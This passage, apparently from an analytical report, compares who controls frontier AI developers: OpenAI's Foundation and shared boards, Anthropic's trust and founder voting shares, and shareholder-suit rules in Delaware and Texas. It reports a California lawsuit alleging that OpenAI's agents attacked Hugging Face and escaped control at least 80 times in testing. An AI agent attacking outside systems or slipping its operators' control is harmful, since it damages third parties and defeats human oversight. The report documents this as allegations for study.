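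Bonta also gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a sale of the company, a change to its mission or a reduction in the rights of the Class N shares. He can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review the proposal. The notice gives him time to go to court, but he has no veto. Under the memorandum, the Foundation's directors decide whether to give up the Class N shares altogether.

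The memorandum also lets the attorney general take a dispute over its terms to a San Francisco court, whereas only stockholders can enforce the ordinary duties of a public benefit corporation. An attorney general is elected and so is accountable to the public in a way that founders and trustees are not. But a later attorney general may care less about AI or want OpenAI's support.

### Musk's lawsuit and California's

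As a donor, Musk tried to enforce the mission by suing in 2024. He claimed that Altman and others had turned a charity he had funded into a business that enriched them. If he had won, the court might have forced out some of OpenAI's leaders shortly before the company planned to list its shares. He lost in 2026 because he had sued too late, according to Eadicicco and Duffy (2026), in *OpenAI files for IPO*. His lawyer said he would appeal.

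The case was decided on the timing of the lawsuit, so the result does not show that OpenAI kept its promises. But the case does suggest that donors are poor guardians of a mission meant to last for decades, because they may not notice a gradual change until they have lost the right to challenge it. Musk also owns a competitor, which gave him his own reasons for wanting OpenAI to lose.

California brought a second case on 16 November 2026, when Bonta sued both the Foundation and OpenAI Group over a July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. His office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The Associated Press' *California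 Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them.

OpenAI replied that every major laboratory has the same problem and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet tested the allegations. If they are true, nonprofit control did not prevent the kind of carelessness its supporters hoped it would prevent. The claims described in news reports rest on public nuisance and unfair competition law, which apply to businesses of any kind. Bonta could therefore have brought them against a founder-controlled company.

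### Directors who sit on both boards

When the recapitalisation closed, the Foundation had eight directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI said this would avoid "fragmented governance". In July 2026 OpenAI appointed two finance executives, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards. In September the Foundation added to its board Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once led OpenAI's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Christiano joined the safety committee and may attend the company's board meetings but not vote.

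Christiano's appointment met a condition that, within a year, a second person serve on the Foundation's board but not the company's. OpenAI had said that an existing director would give up a seat on the company's board to meet the condition, but nobody did, and it recruited Christiano instead. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of the deal, accepts that the Foundation has met the minimum requirement but argues that it has not fulfilled the requirement's purpose.

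Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors are also directors of the company they supervise. If all 11 vote, a decision to replace the company's board needs six votes, and at least four of those must come from people who sit on that board. Altman, who runs the company, also has a vote at the Foundation.

The overlap between the two boards matters less in law on safety questions than it first appears, because directors must put the mission first on either board. The greater danger is that the same nine people decide which questions count as safety questions. They also represent both sides when the financial interests of the Foundation and the company differ, for example over how much equity the Foundation should receive.

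Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than the earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But she said of the shared directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She added that outsiders struggle to judge such a company's governance because it has to publish so little. Writing together in 2024, Aprill, Loui and Jill Horwitz, another scholar of nonprofit law, treated the attempt to dismiss Altman as a test of whether a charity's board can in practice control a business that it controls in law.

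Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the company. The 2023 dismissal of the chief executive complicates his claim, since the nonprofit's directors did use their power. But they could not make the decision last, and most of them lost their seats.

Directors can also profit from OpenAI without owning any of it. *OpenAI Report Card* says, citing documents from the Musk case, that Altman has more than $2 billion invested in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. About two months after the settlement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras. Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, own shares in Cerebras. The review calls this self-dealing. Even if every contract was fair, a director who owns part of a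 chip supplier could lose money when OpenAI slows down and buys less computing. Neither the 2019 rule on conflicts, which limited stakes in OpenAI's own partnership, nor a ban on paying out a charity's surplus covers stakes in its suppliers.

### The Foundation's own wealth

At the end of 2025, the Foundation's shares and rights to further shares were worth about $167 billion. It gave away about $41 million that year, or roughly $1 for every $4,000 of assets (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). Aguilar has asked whether it is a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk" (The Chronicle of Philanthropy). The Foundation would have to sell shares to spend most of its wealth.

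During a funding round in early 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* put the Foundation's stake at over $180 billion. The round closed in March at a valuation of $852 billion, which suggests that new shares had diluted the stake to a little over a fifth of the company. A delay that lowered the company's value by $100 billion would then cost the Foundation more than $20 billion. The Foundation's wealth could therefore count against caution even if no director were greedy, because a director might sincerely object that the money could pay for medical research or work on AI safety.

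Aguilar and Bracy note that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still appoint the board through its Class N shares. They raise this as a warning to investors, who would then be funding a company whose controller had no financial interest in its success. But anyone who wants a body with no claim on profits to have the final say should welcome such a sale, because the Foundation would have cash for its grants and would no longer lose money by delaying a model.

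### Plans to list the shares

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026. *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reported in September that Altman thought it was an "ill-advised moment to go public". In November, Brockman said the company would probably be ready to go public in 2027, according to UA.News' *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says*.

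Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI's March 2026 round, but $35 billion of that depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Both conditions give OpenAI a reason to move quickly. Amazon cannot vote out the Foundation's directors, but it can withhold the $35 billion if OpenAI meets neither condition.

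A listing would require OpenAI to disclose more, which would partly address Aprill's complaint. It would also bring in shareholders who could not elect the directors. They might press for weaker conditions if they thought the Foundation's powers were holding down the share price.

### Foundation-owned companies in Denmark

Charities have controlled large businesses for much longer in Denmark, where foundations control the brewer Carlsberg, the shipping group Maersk and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Novo Nordisk's foundation has about 28% of the equity, close to the OpenAI Foundation's original stake, but about 77% of the votes, because its shares carry extra voting rights.

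Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School, who has studied foundation-owned companies for decades, found in a 2018 article with three co-authors that such companies borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer than others. The researchers estimated that a foundation-owned company had roughly a 60% chance of lasting 40 years, compared with about 10% for companies with other owners. Earlier studies had found that foundation-owned companies were about as profitable as others, which surprised economists who expected managers without profit-seeking owners to become lazy.

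The survival figures probably overstate how much foundation ownership helps companies survive. Founders tend to leave a company to a foundation after it has succeeded, so the foundation-owned companies in the comparison were stronger to begin with.

The study most relevant to OpenAI, by Thomsen and the Yale law professor Henry Hansmann, covered 113 Danish companies between 2003 and 2008. They measured "managerial distance", or how separate the foundation's leaders were from the people running the company, and found that companies performed better where the distance was greater. The correlation does not prove that separate boards caused the better results, but it is unfavorable to OpenAI's structure, in which the Foundation and the company share nine directors.

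Danish foundations have also shown that they can enforce their decisions. In October 2025, after Novo Nordisk's shares had fallen sharply, its foundation wanted faster change. The chairman and the other independent directors disagreed and left. Unlike OpenAI's nonprofit board, which failed to prevail in 2023, the foundation did not have to ask investors to give up money for other people's safety. It was pressing for better commercial results, which most investors also wanted.

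American evidence on foundation-owned companies is scarce, partly because since 1969 federal tax law has generally stopped private foundations from holding more than 20% of a business. The limit does not apply to public charities, the category OpenAI's nonprofit has used. Thomsen and his colleagues measured profits, debt and survival, which don't show whether a foundation would stop a profitable company from endangering other people.

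The Danish companies also needed less outside money. A brewer can usually pay for a new plant from its profits or a bank loan, so its foundation can ignore investors for years. OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round. Its Foundation can appoint every director without any investor's consent, but the company still needs investors' money to build its next data centres.

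## Anthropic's division of control between a trust and seven founders

Anthropic's seven founders all worked at OpenAI before they started the company in 2021, and they gave it a different structure. After OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman in 2023, worried investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. That answer would be hard to defend today, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, can now elect most of the directors, and a majority of directors can dismiss the chief executive.

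The founders had no special votes until Anthropic prepared to list its shares. The first of seven drafts of the company's registration statement contained no founder share, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). In August, *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reported that the company wanted to give its founders extra votes to help insulate them from shareholder pressure. The public filing in October gave the founders 50.1% of the general vote and left the trust in place.

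### Five classes of stock

The company has five classes of stock, which the table takes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other insiders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
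| F | Founder LLC | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

Google and Amazon hold Class N stock, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Both build AI models that compete with Anthropic's, so Anthropic has a good reason to keep them out of shareholder votes. But it has also agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud computing and $110 billion on Amazon's. Suppliers on that scale have some control over what Anthropic can train, whatever stock they own.

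Class N shares generally turn into Class A shares when a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. As Google and Amazon sell, the number of ordinary votes will grow, which will dilute the voting power of existing Class A shareholders.

### Who elects the seven directors

The trust fills four of the seven board seats, and the general vote fills the other three. Before the listing, investors who held preferred stock had their own seat. The table shows who had elected each director by early October. It is based on *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong in which loops (2026) worked this out from the company's charter.

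| Director | Who elected the director before the listing | Who fills the seat after it |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Common stockholders | General vote |
| Daniela Amodei | Common stockholders | General vote |
| Yasmin Razavi | Preferred stockholders | General vote |
| Reed Hastings | The trust | The trust |
| Chris Liddell | The trust | The trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | The trust | The trust |
| Vacant | The trust | The trust |

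Because of the empty seat, trust-appointed directors are no longer a majority of those serving. Anthropic announced on 14 April 2026 that they had become a majority when Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. Another director, Jay Kreps, stepped down on 22 May, which left three directors on each side, as the business ethicist Ewan Kingston noted. The trust's majority had lasted 38 days, and the trustees had still not filled the seat in early October.

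Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties on the board. So while the seat stayed empty, Dario Amodei could have won a vote against all three of the trust's directors if the other two directors had supported him.

Outsiders have also struggled to tell which directors the trust chose. Anthropic did not mention the trust when it announced Liddell's appointment in February. Kingston first assumed the trust had appointed Liddell, then decided the company was more likely counting Daniela Amodei towards the trust's majority in April. thezvi describes one of the trust's seats under the new structure as "trickier" than the rest. If the trust needed the founders' help to fill its fourth seat, it could be sure of only three of the seven seats.

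### How the founders cast their votes

Each continuing founder has one vote on how Founder LLC uses its Class F share, and a majority decides. Any four of the seven can therefore direct 50.1% of the general vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not a member of the LLC and has no say in how it votes.

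Each founder's own Class A stock adds another 1.6% of all votes, which he or she can cast independently. If the seven agree, they have

50.1% + (7 × 1.6%) ≈ 61%.

The four founders needed for a majority would have about 56.5% of the vote, although together they own only about 7% of the company's value. They could outvote the other three founders and every outside investor combined.

These figures come from a prospectus that Anthropic issued before it set the price, and the final terms of the listing match them. Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November that it was selling 956,351,354 new shares and that existing stockholders were selling 23,648,646. According to Financial Express, each founder planned in the earlier prospectus to sell 3,378,378 shares. For seven founders that comes to exactly 23,648,646, so they sold what they had planned to, for about $280 million each before costs. The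 banks running the sale also had 30 days to buy up to 147 million more shares, which would lower the founders' combined vote by only about 0.2 percentage points.

Sales by the strategic partners could reduce the founders' voting power further. If all the non-voting stock eventually became Class A stock, the founders' share of that class would fall from about 22% to 13%, and their combined vote would fall from 61% to 56%, still enough to win every ordinary vote.

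If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F share's votes are split in the same proportion as everyone else's, according to The Legal 500. Suppose three founders support a merger, three oppose it and one abstains. If 60% of the Class A votes favour the merger, Founder LLC must cast 60% of its votes for it and 40% against. Class A holders then decide the outcome, and outside investors own more than three-quarters of that class, so the founders have a strong reason to settle their differences before a vote.

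Amodei has less power under these rules than Musk has at SpaceX. He needs three of the other six founders to win a vote, and four of the six could vote him off the board. Their independence is harder to judge. One is his sister, who runs the company with him, and the other five work there. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* observes that the seven have stayed united since they founded Anthropic and that some have known one another for more than a decade. Such a group may catch one member's mistake, but its members may also share blind spots.

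### What happens as founders leave

The founders' control has no fixed end date. It can become more concentrated, because the Class F share keeps 50.1% of the vote however many members Founder LLC has. Three founders could direct that vote if five remained, and two could if only three remained.

The share and the employees' Class E stock both end about a year and a half after the group first has fewer than three members. Several founders could work at Anthropic for decades, and thezvi expects the share to outlast the period in which the company thinks AI will transform the world.

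After that, the trust will be the most powerful body left. The board will split into three groups of similar size, whose members serve three-year terms, according to KSL. Investors will then control the general vote but will be able to replace only some directors each year. Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust's stock disappears or passes to someone who does not share its mission. The directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit, although these leave them a great deal of discretion.

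### The trust and its trustees

Anthropic created the LTBT in 2023 as a purpose trust, which exists to carry out a stated aim. Here that is the company's aim of developing advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. An ordinary trust instead holds property for named people, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. The property the LTBT holds is the single Class T share.

The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic and its founders chose the first trustees, including Paul Christiano, who has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. The trust's power over Anthropic's board grew in stages, and Anthropic promised that the trust would be able to elect a majority by September 2027.

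The trust has no vote on mergers, shareholder proposals or most other general matters. It can still influence some of them through the directors it chooses, because the board must approve a merger or a change to the charter before stockholders vote on it. The trustees cannot direct the company themselves. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they cannot dismiss Amodei but can choose directors who might dismiss him.

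A purpose trust has no beneficiaries to sue its trustees, so its founders have to decide who can. John Morley, a Yale law professor, and two lawyers from Anthropic's law firm wrote in 2023 that the company can sue to enforce the terms of its trust, as can stockholders who have owned enough stock for long enough. The people the trust is meant to help cannot sue, and the trust has no obvious counterpart to the two attorneys general who persuaded OpenAI to keep its nonprofit in control.

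### Whether stockholders could override the trustees

Anthropic described the trust as an experiment. In 2023 it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety commitments, argued in 2024 that the trust might be powerless because a supermajority of investors could end it. Anthropic had not disclosed the size of that supermajority, so outsiders could not tell whether a few big investors would be enough. He later examined the company's charter, which contained voting thresholds and also required 75% of the board to approve changes to the trust's powers. He found this only slightly reassuring, because the trust agreement, a separate document that Anthropic had not published, might have contained another way to override the trustees.

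Before November 2025, the charter offered two routes for deciding the trust's future. One required 75% of the voting power, excluding the trust's share and some non-voting stock, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026) on Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses an AI model to check its entries. The other required majorities of the founders' stock and the preferred stock. If that is right, the founders had a say in the decision well before they had most of the votes.

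By October 2026 the charter gave stockholders no way to override the trust. loops found that converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent and supermajorities of several other classes. He concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement, which was still private. An override there would fit Fortune's report in June that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust.

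### Whether founders and employees can overrule it now

According to thezvi's reading of the October filing, the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust. If so, the people who run Anthropic now have a power that its investors used to hold.

Founders and employees could get around the trustees only if the charter or the trust agreement contained a special procedure for doing so, because ordinary company law would not give them this power. The board of a Delaware company must approve any change to the charter before stockholders vote on it, and a class of stock gets its own vote on an amendment that would harm its special rights. The trust elects most of the board and holds the only Class T share, so it has two chances to stop an amendment that would weaken it.

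Class E seems designed to give employees a vote on changes to the structure itself, since Anthropic would otherwise have little reason to create it. Employees already own Class A stock, which gives them an ordinary vote and a share of the company's value. Class E gives them only a vote on "certain limited matters", and it expires together with the founders' share. thezvi is therefore probably right about who has to agree. The cover of the registration statement does not list the limited matters or state the majority each group would need. A rule requiring 90% of Class E would protect the trust much better than one requiring 51%.

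| Who wants to change the trust's powers | Whether they could do it without the others |
|---|---|
| The trustees | No, because an amendment also needs the general vote, which the founders control |
| The founders | No, because the trust's directors and its Class T share can block an amendment |
| Founders and employees together | Yes, on thezvi's reading |
| Outside investors | Almost certainly not |

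Outside investors have about 39% of the general vote, so they could not form a majority in any vote that counted the Class F share. If the old 75% threshold still applied and excluded that share, investors would need the support of about 97% of the Class A stock not owned by the founders, who own about 22% of that class. Either way, the founders have in effect gained a veto over any attempt by investors to remove the trust.

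It is less clear whether employees would be a check on the founders. Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares an employee has pledged to charity, according to thezvi. People who have given up most of their stock lose less of their own money when the company delays a model, and Anthropic may have wanted such people to have the most say. But they may still care how much the charities will receive, which would give them the same financial incentive as the OpenAI Foundation. Most of these votes would also belong to early employees who received a lot of stock and are likely to know the founders well. At OpenAI in 2023, employees sided with the chief executive against the board.

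### Why Anthropic added founder votes to a trust

Anthropic told prospective investors that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It also warned them that its structure could lead to decisions that hurt its finances in the short, medium or long term. Investors can treat the warning as a legally required disclosure, but the other claim is the company's opinion of its own founders, and nobody can test it until caution costs the company a lot of money.

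A better argument is that the trust cannot defend itself against investors. Without the Class F share, outside holders would have more than three-quarters of the general vote. They could choose three of the seven directors, pass shareholder proposals and perhaps gather the supermajority needed to end the trust. The founders' votes prevent this. According to UA.News, Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that these votes also make an unwanted merger or takeover bid harder.

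The timing also made sense, because founders who want such votes need to get them before their company goes public. The founders of the internet company Cloudflare tried to strengthen their control seven years after it went public and ended up in court in Delaware, according to The Legal 500.

Anthropic could have protected the trust differently, by giving the trustees either the 50.1% or a veto over any change to their own powers. It gave the 50.1% to the founders, who already manage the company. That choice is easier to defend if the founders' personal interests are weak, and The Straits Times reports that they have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. But the pledge does not limit how they vote or give anyone the right to remove them.

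Voting control also does not free Anthropic from needing money. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and sold another $79 billion of new stock in November. Together these would cover less than a quarter of the roughly $895 billion it has committed to purchases and leases. Most of the rest has to come from customers or new investors, and both might lose patience with a company that withheld its best model.

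### Objections to the trustees and the founders

Outsiders, including those who buy shares or pay for Claude, cannot replace either group. The founders choose how to vote the Class F share, and the trustees choose the next trustees. Because the founders helped pick the first trustees, their influence may persist through the successors those trustees chose. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) accepts that the structure could protect long-term research from demands for quick returns, but objects that it leaves decisions about safety, access and acceptable uses to a small group for years.

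Anthropic can reply, with some justification, that a body open to outside control would be open to investors, because they have the most money to spend on winning control. But Anthropic could let a court, a regulator or a group of independent scientists nominate a trustee without giving shareholders any more power.

Critics also doubt that the trustees know enough about AI. Kingston found that the trust had shrunk to three people by mid-2026, although Anthropic intends it to have five. The three were Neil Buddy Shah, who works in global health, Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist, and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve. Christiano and the other early trustee with a background in AI safety had left. Kingston thought the remaining trustees could represent concerns about foreign policy and economic disruption well, but were weaker on the danger that people lose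 control of AI. He noted one sign of concern about this danger, Bernanke's endorsement of a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

thezvi makes a similar complaint and calls the trust a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its choice of directors supports him. Hastings co-founded Netflix, Narasimhan runs a drug company, and Liddell was finance chief at Microsoft and General Motors before he worked in the White House. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. They may be good at running large organisations and at asking hard questions of executives, and Narasimhan's industry knows a lot about testing dangerous products. But none of the three has built or tested a frontier model. The chair of OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, is a computer scientist.

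Trustees can hire experts, and they don't need to understand every test to notice that executives are evading a question. Their job is harder when Anthropic's own researchers disagree about a model, because the most expert people available to the board are the founders, who may be parties to the dispute.

The trustees must be financially disinterested, but the directors they elect need not be. Hastings and Liddell each have 9,410 shares, worth about $780,000 at the offer price, and Narasimhan has 176,050, worth about $14.6 million. According to Financial Express, a charitable fund that Hastings set up expressed interest before the listing in buying up to $300 million of stock, and Liddell and his wife expressed interest in buying up to $3 million. These sums are small compared with the founders' holdings, and Hastings could not keep the fund's profits. Still, a long delay could reduce the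 value of all three directors' shares.

### A dispute over releasing one model

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that would bring in $20 billion over the next year. Some of its testers think the model might help an attacker shut down a power grid. Amodei believes the safeguards are good enough and wants to release the model on Monday. The trustees, who have heard about the tests from a director, think the company should wait six months.

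Amodei can go ahead unless the board stops him. The trustees' first difficulty is finding out in time, since they do not work at the company. The cover of the registration statement gives them power over directors but mentions no right to see test results or be notified of a release.

If the dispute reaches a six-member board, the trust's three directors might vote to wait and the other three to release. Under the charter in force before the listing, Amodei would break the tie in his own favour. The trustees could prevent this by filling the empty seat before Monday with someone who shares their view, and the board would then vote four to three for waiting.

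One of the trust's own directors might also side with Amodei. The trustees cannot order her to change her vote, since a director must use her own judgement about what is good for the company, but they can remove her and elect someone else. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a stockholder suit over the lost $20 billion would probably fail.

If Amodei then defied the board, the four directors could dismiss him as chief executive. He would keep his vote in Founder LLC and his seat on the board, because the general vote fills that seat. A charter like SpaceX's would prevent the dismissal.

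The founders could use their 50.1% of the general vote to replace only the three directors whom the trust does not elect, so the decision to wait would stand. To reverse it, they would have to win over the employees and use whatever procedure lets the two groups overrule the trust. If that took a few days, a popular chief executive could probably get the release he wanted. Several months would give the trust most of the delay it wanted, and perhaps give the testers time to settle the question.

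Now suppose instead that Amodei and the other founders want to hold the model back, while the trustees want it released because they fear that a less careful rival will take the market. The trust's four directors could dismiss Amodei and appoint a chief executive who would release it. The founders' votes would protect them from investors who wanted the $20 billion, but to stop the trustees they would need enough employees to help them overrule the trust before the new chief executive released the model.

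## The case for legal limits on whoever holds control

In a dispute like that one, everyone with a say works for Anthropic, invests in it or holds a post the company created. People who depend on the power grid have no say. Critics who focus on those people think choosing among founders, investors and trustees matters less than making whoever is in charge answer to someone outside the company.

Shaunna Thomas, who runs the campaign group Guardrails Action, took this view on the day Anthropic listed. "Calling yourself a public benefit corporation doesn't make the pressure to deliver profits disappear," she said, according to Common Dreams' *‘Stop the Tech Oligarchs’*. She wants political leaders to make AI companies pay for the harm they cause and to give workers bargaining power over how employers use AI, demands that don't depend on who holds the votes.

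According to Platypus Economics' *Justin Wolfers Explains the Real Risks of Anthropic’s IPO* (2026), the economist Justin Wolfers credits Anthropic with taking safety seriously but still wants regulation. He warns that today's promises might not last and that other developers might be less responsible. The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, makes a financial version of the argument. In its introduction to *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026), a discussion with the researchers Advait Arun, Matthew Scherer and Brian Chen, it points out that people who own no AI stocks would still bear the risks of a downturn.

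Critics also worry that the people a private safeguard restrains may be able to remove it. Dissolving Anthropic's trust requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of shareholders, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). If that vote counts the founders' own 50.1%, together they could dissolve the trust without anyone else's support. But Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, who spoke to NPR, reads the structure much as thezvi does and thinks the founders would need the employees' support. Even if the trust survives, how well it works depends largely on who the trustees are. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five of them was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

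### What shareholders can enforce in Delaware

Under company law, almost the only people who can challenge a controller in court are shareholders. Directors owe the company and its shareholders a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before acting, and a duty of loyalty, which forbids them to put their own interests first. A shareholder who thinks directors have broken these duties can bring a derivative suit, a claim on the company's behalf. Any money recovered normally goes to the company.

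Shareholder suits can concern safety. After two Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, shareholders sued Boeing's directors for failing to monitor safety, and insurers paid the company $237.5 million to settle. The passengers' families had to bring their own claims.

A controlling shareholder used to owe much the same two duties as a director, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A Guide for Boards Evaluating Conflicted Transactions Under the Amended Delaware Law* (2025). In 2024 a Delaware judge applied them to a controller who used his votes to change how a company was run. Those duties could have mattered at an AI developer if a founder used her votes to replace cautious directors.

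In March 2025, Delaware changed its law so that controlling shareholders no longer owe damages for carelessness, though they still do for disloyalty, bad faith or taking an improper personal benefit. A founder who replaced a cautious board because she had misread a safety report would now owe shareholders no damages if she had acted in good faith.

The amended Delaware Code defines a controller as anyone with most of the votes for directors or the right to choose most of the board. A holder with a third of the votes can also qualify if it has enough power over management. Anthropic therefore seems to have two controllers, Founder LLC and the trust, and the law would shield both from damages for carelessness.

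The changes also make it easier for a controller to do business with her own company. Shareholders generally cannot undo such a deal or win damages over it if a committee of at least two disinterested directors approved it in good faith, or if disinterested shareholders voted for it. A controller who wants to take the company private needs both approvals, unless she can show the deal is fair.

A Clearway Energy shareholder challenged these rules after the company bought a wind-power asset from its majority owner, allegedly at too high a price. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the rules on 27 February 2026, as Bookout, Micheletti and colleagues report in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions Providing Safe Harbors*.

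Shareholders can also see less of what happens inside a company. They may still inspect board minutes and certain other formal records, but to get emails they must prove a "compelling need" with clear and convincing evidence, according to *New Day, New Rules* (Micheletti, Parker and Rosenello, 2026). The lawyers, whose firm advises large companies, welcome this as relief from invasive demands. At an AI developer, though, an engineer's warning about a model is more likely to be in an email than in the minutes, especially if nobody told the board.

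### Who can enforce a public benefit

The public cannot enforce a public benefit corporation's balancing duty, because under the Delaware Code directors owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. A customer or bystander injured by a model can still sue the company for the injury, as they could sue any other company.

Shareholders can enforce the duty if they own enough stock, and the amount a suit requires varies enormously between developers.

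| Company | Type of suit | Minimum stake |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | To enforce the balancing duty | $2 million |
| OpenAI | To enforce the balancing duty | 2%, or about $17 billion at its March 2026 valuation |
| SpaceX | On the company's behalf | 3%, or about $53 billion at its listing price |

The $2 million alternative applies only to listed companies, so OpenAI's investors would find it far easier to sue after a listing.

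Even a shareholder with enough stock to sue would struggle to win, because the law protects almost any informed decision by directors who have no conflict of interest. Owning shares does not by itself create a conflict over the duty to balance interests, so the founders' $20 billion stakes would not normally help the shareholder's case. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director with no conflict who fails to balance those interests has not acted disloyally or in bad faith, so the company can shield her from damages.

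A public benefit corporation must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has served its stated purpose. It sets its own objectives and standards for the report. It does not have to publish the report or let an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require that. A frontier developer could release several generations of models between reports.

### How SpaceX limits suits

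SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, according to Fortune. Delaware judges have long held that an unfair act does not become permissible just because it is legally possible. Texas took a different approach, according to The Texas Lawbook, with a 2025 law that gave directors more protection and let companies require shareholders to own as much as 3% of the stock before bringing a derivative suit. Delaware sets no such minimum for ordinary companies.

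SpaceX set the ownership threshold for shareholders to sue over a director's breach of duty at the full 3%. According to *How SpaceX's IPO Locks the Courthouse Door on Shareholders*, by the litigation funder Deminor, pension officials said that probably only Musk could meet it. That is slightly too strong, because shareholders may combine their stakes, and eleven investors with $5 billion each would have enough. They would then have to prove that the breach involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's legal powers, so gross carelessness with a dangerous model would not be enough.

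SpaceX's *S-1/A*, its preliminary prospectus, also states that shareholders must bring almost every claim in the Texas Business Court, including claims under the Securities Exchange Act, the main federal law against misleading people who trade shares. Congress gave federal courts sole power over those claims, and SpaceX admits that its attempt to send them to a state court is untested. If a court refuses in a final ruling to transfer a claim there, the shareholder must go to arbitration, a private hearing in place of a trial. If a court rules out arbitration too, the case goes to a federal court in Houston or, failing that, to a local state court.

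SpaceX shareholders cannot sue as a class, wherever their claims are heard. Suppose SpaceX concealed a serious AI accident and a million shareholders each lost $2,000 when the news came out. Their combined claim of $2 billion would easily justify paying for lawyers and expert witnesses. A single shareholder would have to spend far more than $2,000 on the same case, so she would probably give up. SpaceX itself warns that the extra cost of suing could exceed what a shareholder with a small claim could recover.

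Law professor Mohsen Manesh, writing in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026), argues that the real purpose of the arrangement is to block class actions. He thinks SpaceX expects Exchange Act claims to go to arbitration, because federal arbitration law generally protects bans on class actions. A critic told Fortune that arbitration would also remove the right to appeal. Manesh notes that the bylaws allow a full appeal, but a court might hold that federal law prevents companies from adding one.

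Until September 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission made it hard for companies to go public if they required shareholders to arbitrate disputes. When it relaxed that policy, Delaware responded by forbidding its corporations to require arbitration of claims about their internal affairs, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer to Implement the SEC's New* (2026). As Delaware corporations, Anthropic and OpenAI cannot copy SpaceX's arbitration terms unless a court decides that federal arbitration law overrides the state's ban.

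A company can choose which state's law governs its shareholders' rights, but it has much less choice about the safety laws of the places where it sells its products. This is a good reason to put limits on AI in those safety laws.

### When the law reaches a controller

For years, Meta resisted shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and Zuckerberg's votes prevented them from forcing the company to act. In August 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, The Straits Times reported. Outside pressure achieved what shareholder votes had not, but only after children had used the products for years.

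Financial penalties work less well on a controller who owns little of the company. Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta's equity, so he bears about $2.3 billion of an $18 billion payment. An order to withdraw a model is equally effective whatever the controller's stake, so regulators who face founders with small stakes may need the power to halt a company's activities as well as to fine it.

### What regulators can compel

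Most public rules aimed at AI developers require them to disclose information. Only the European Union's rules clearly allow a regulator to take a general-purpose model off the market.

| Measure | What it can compel | What it leaves to the company |
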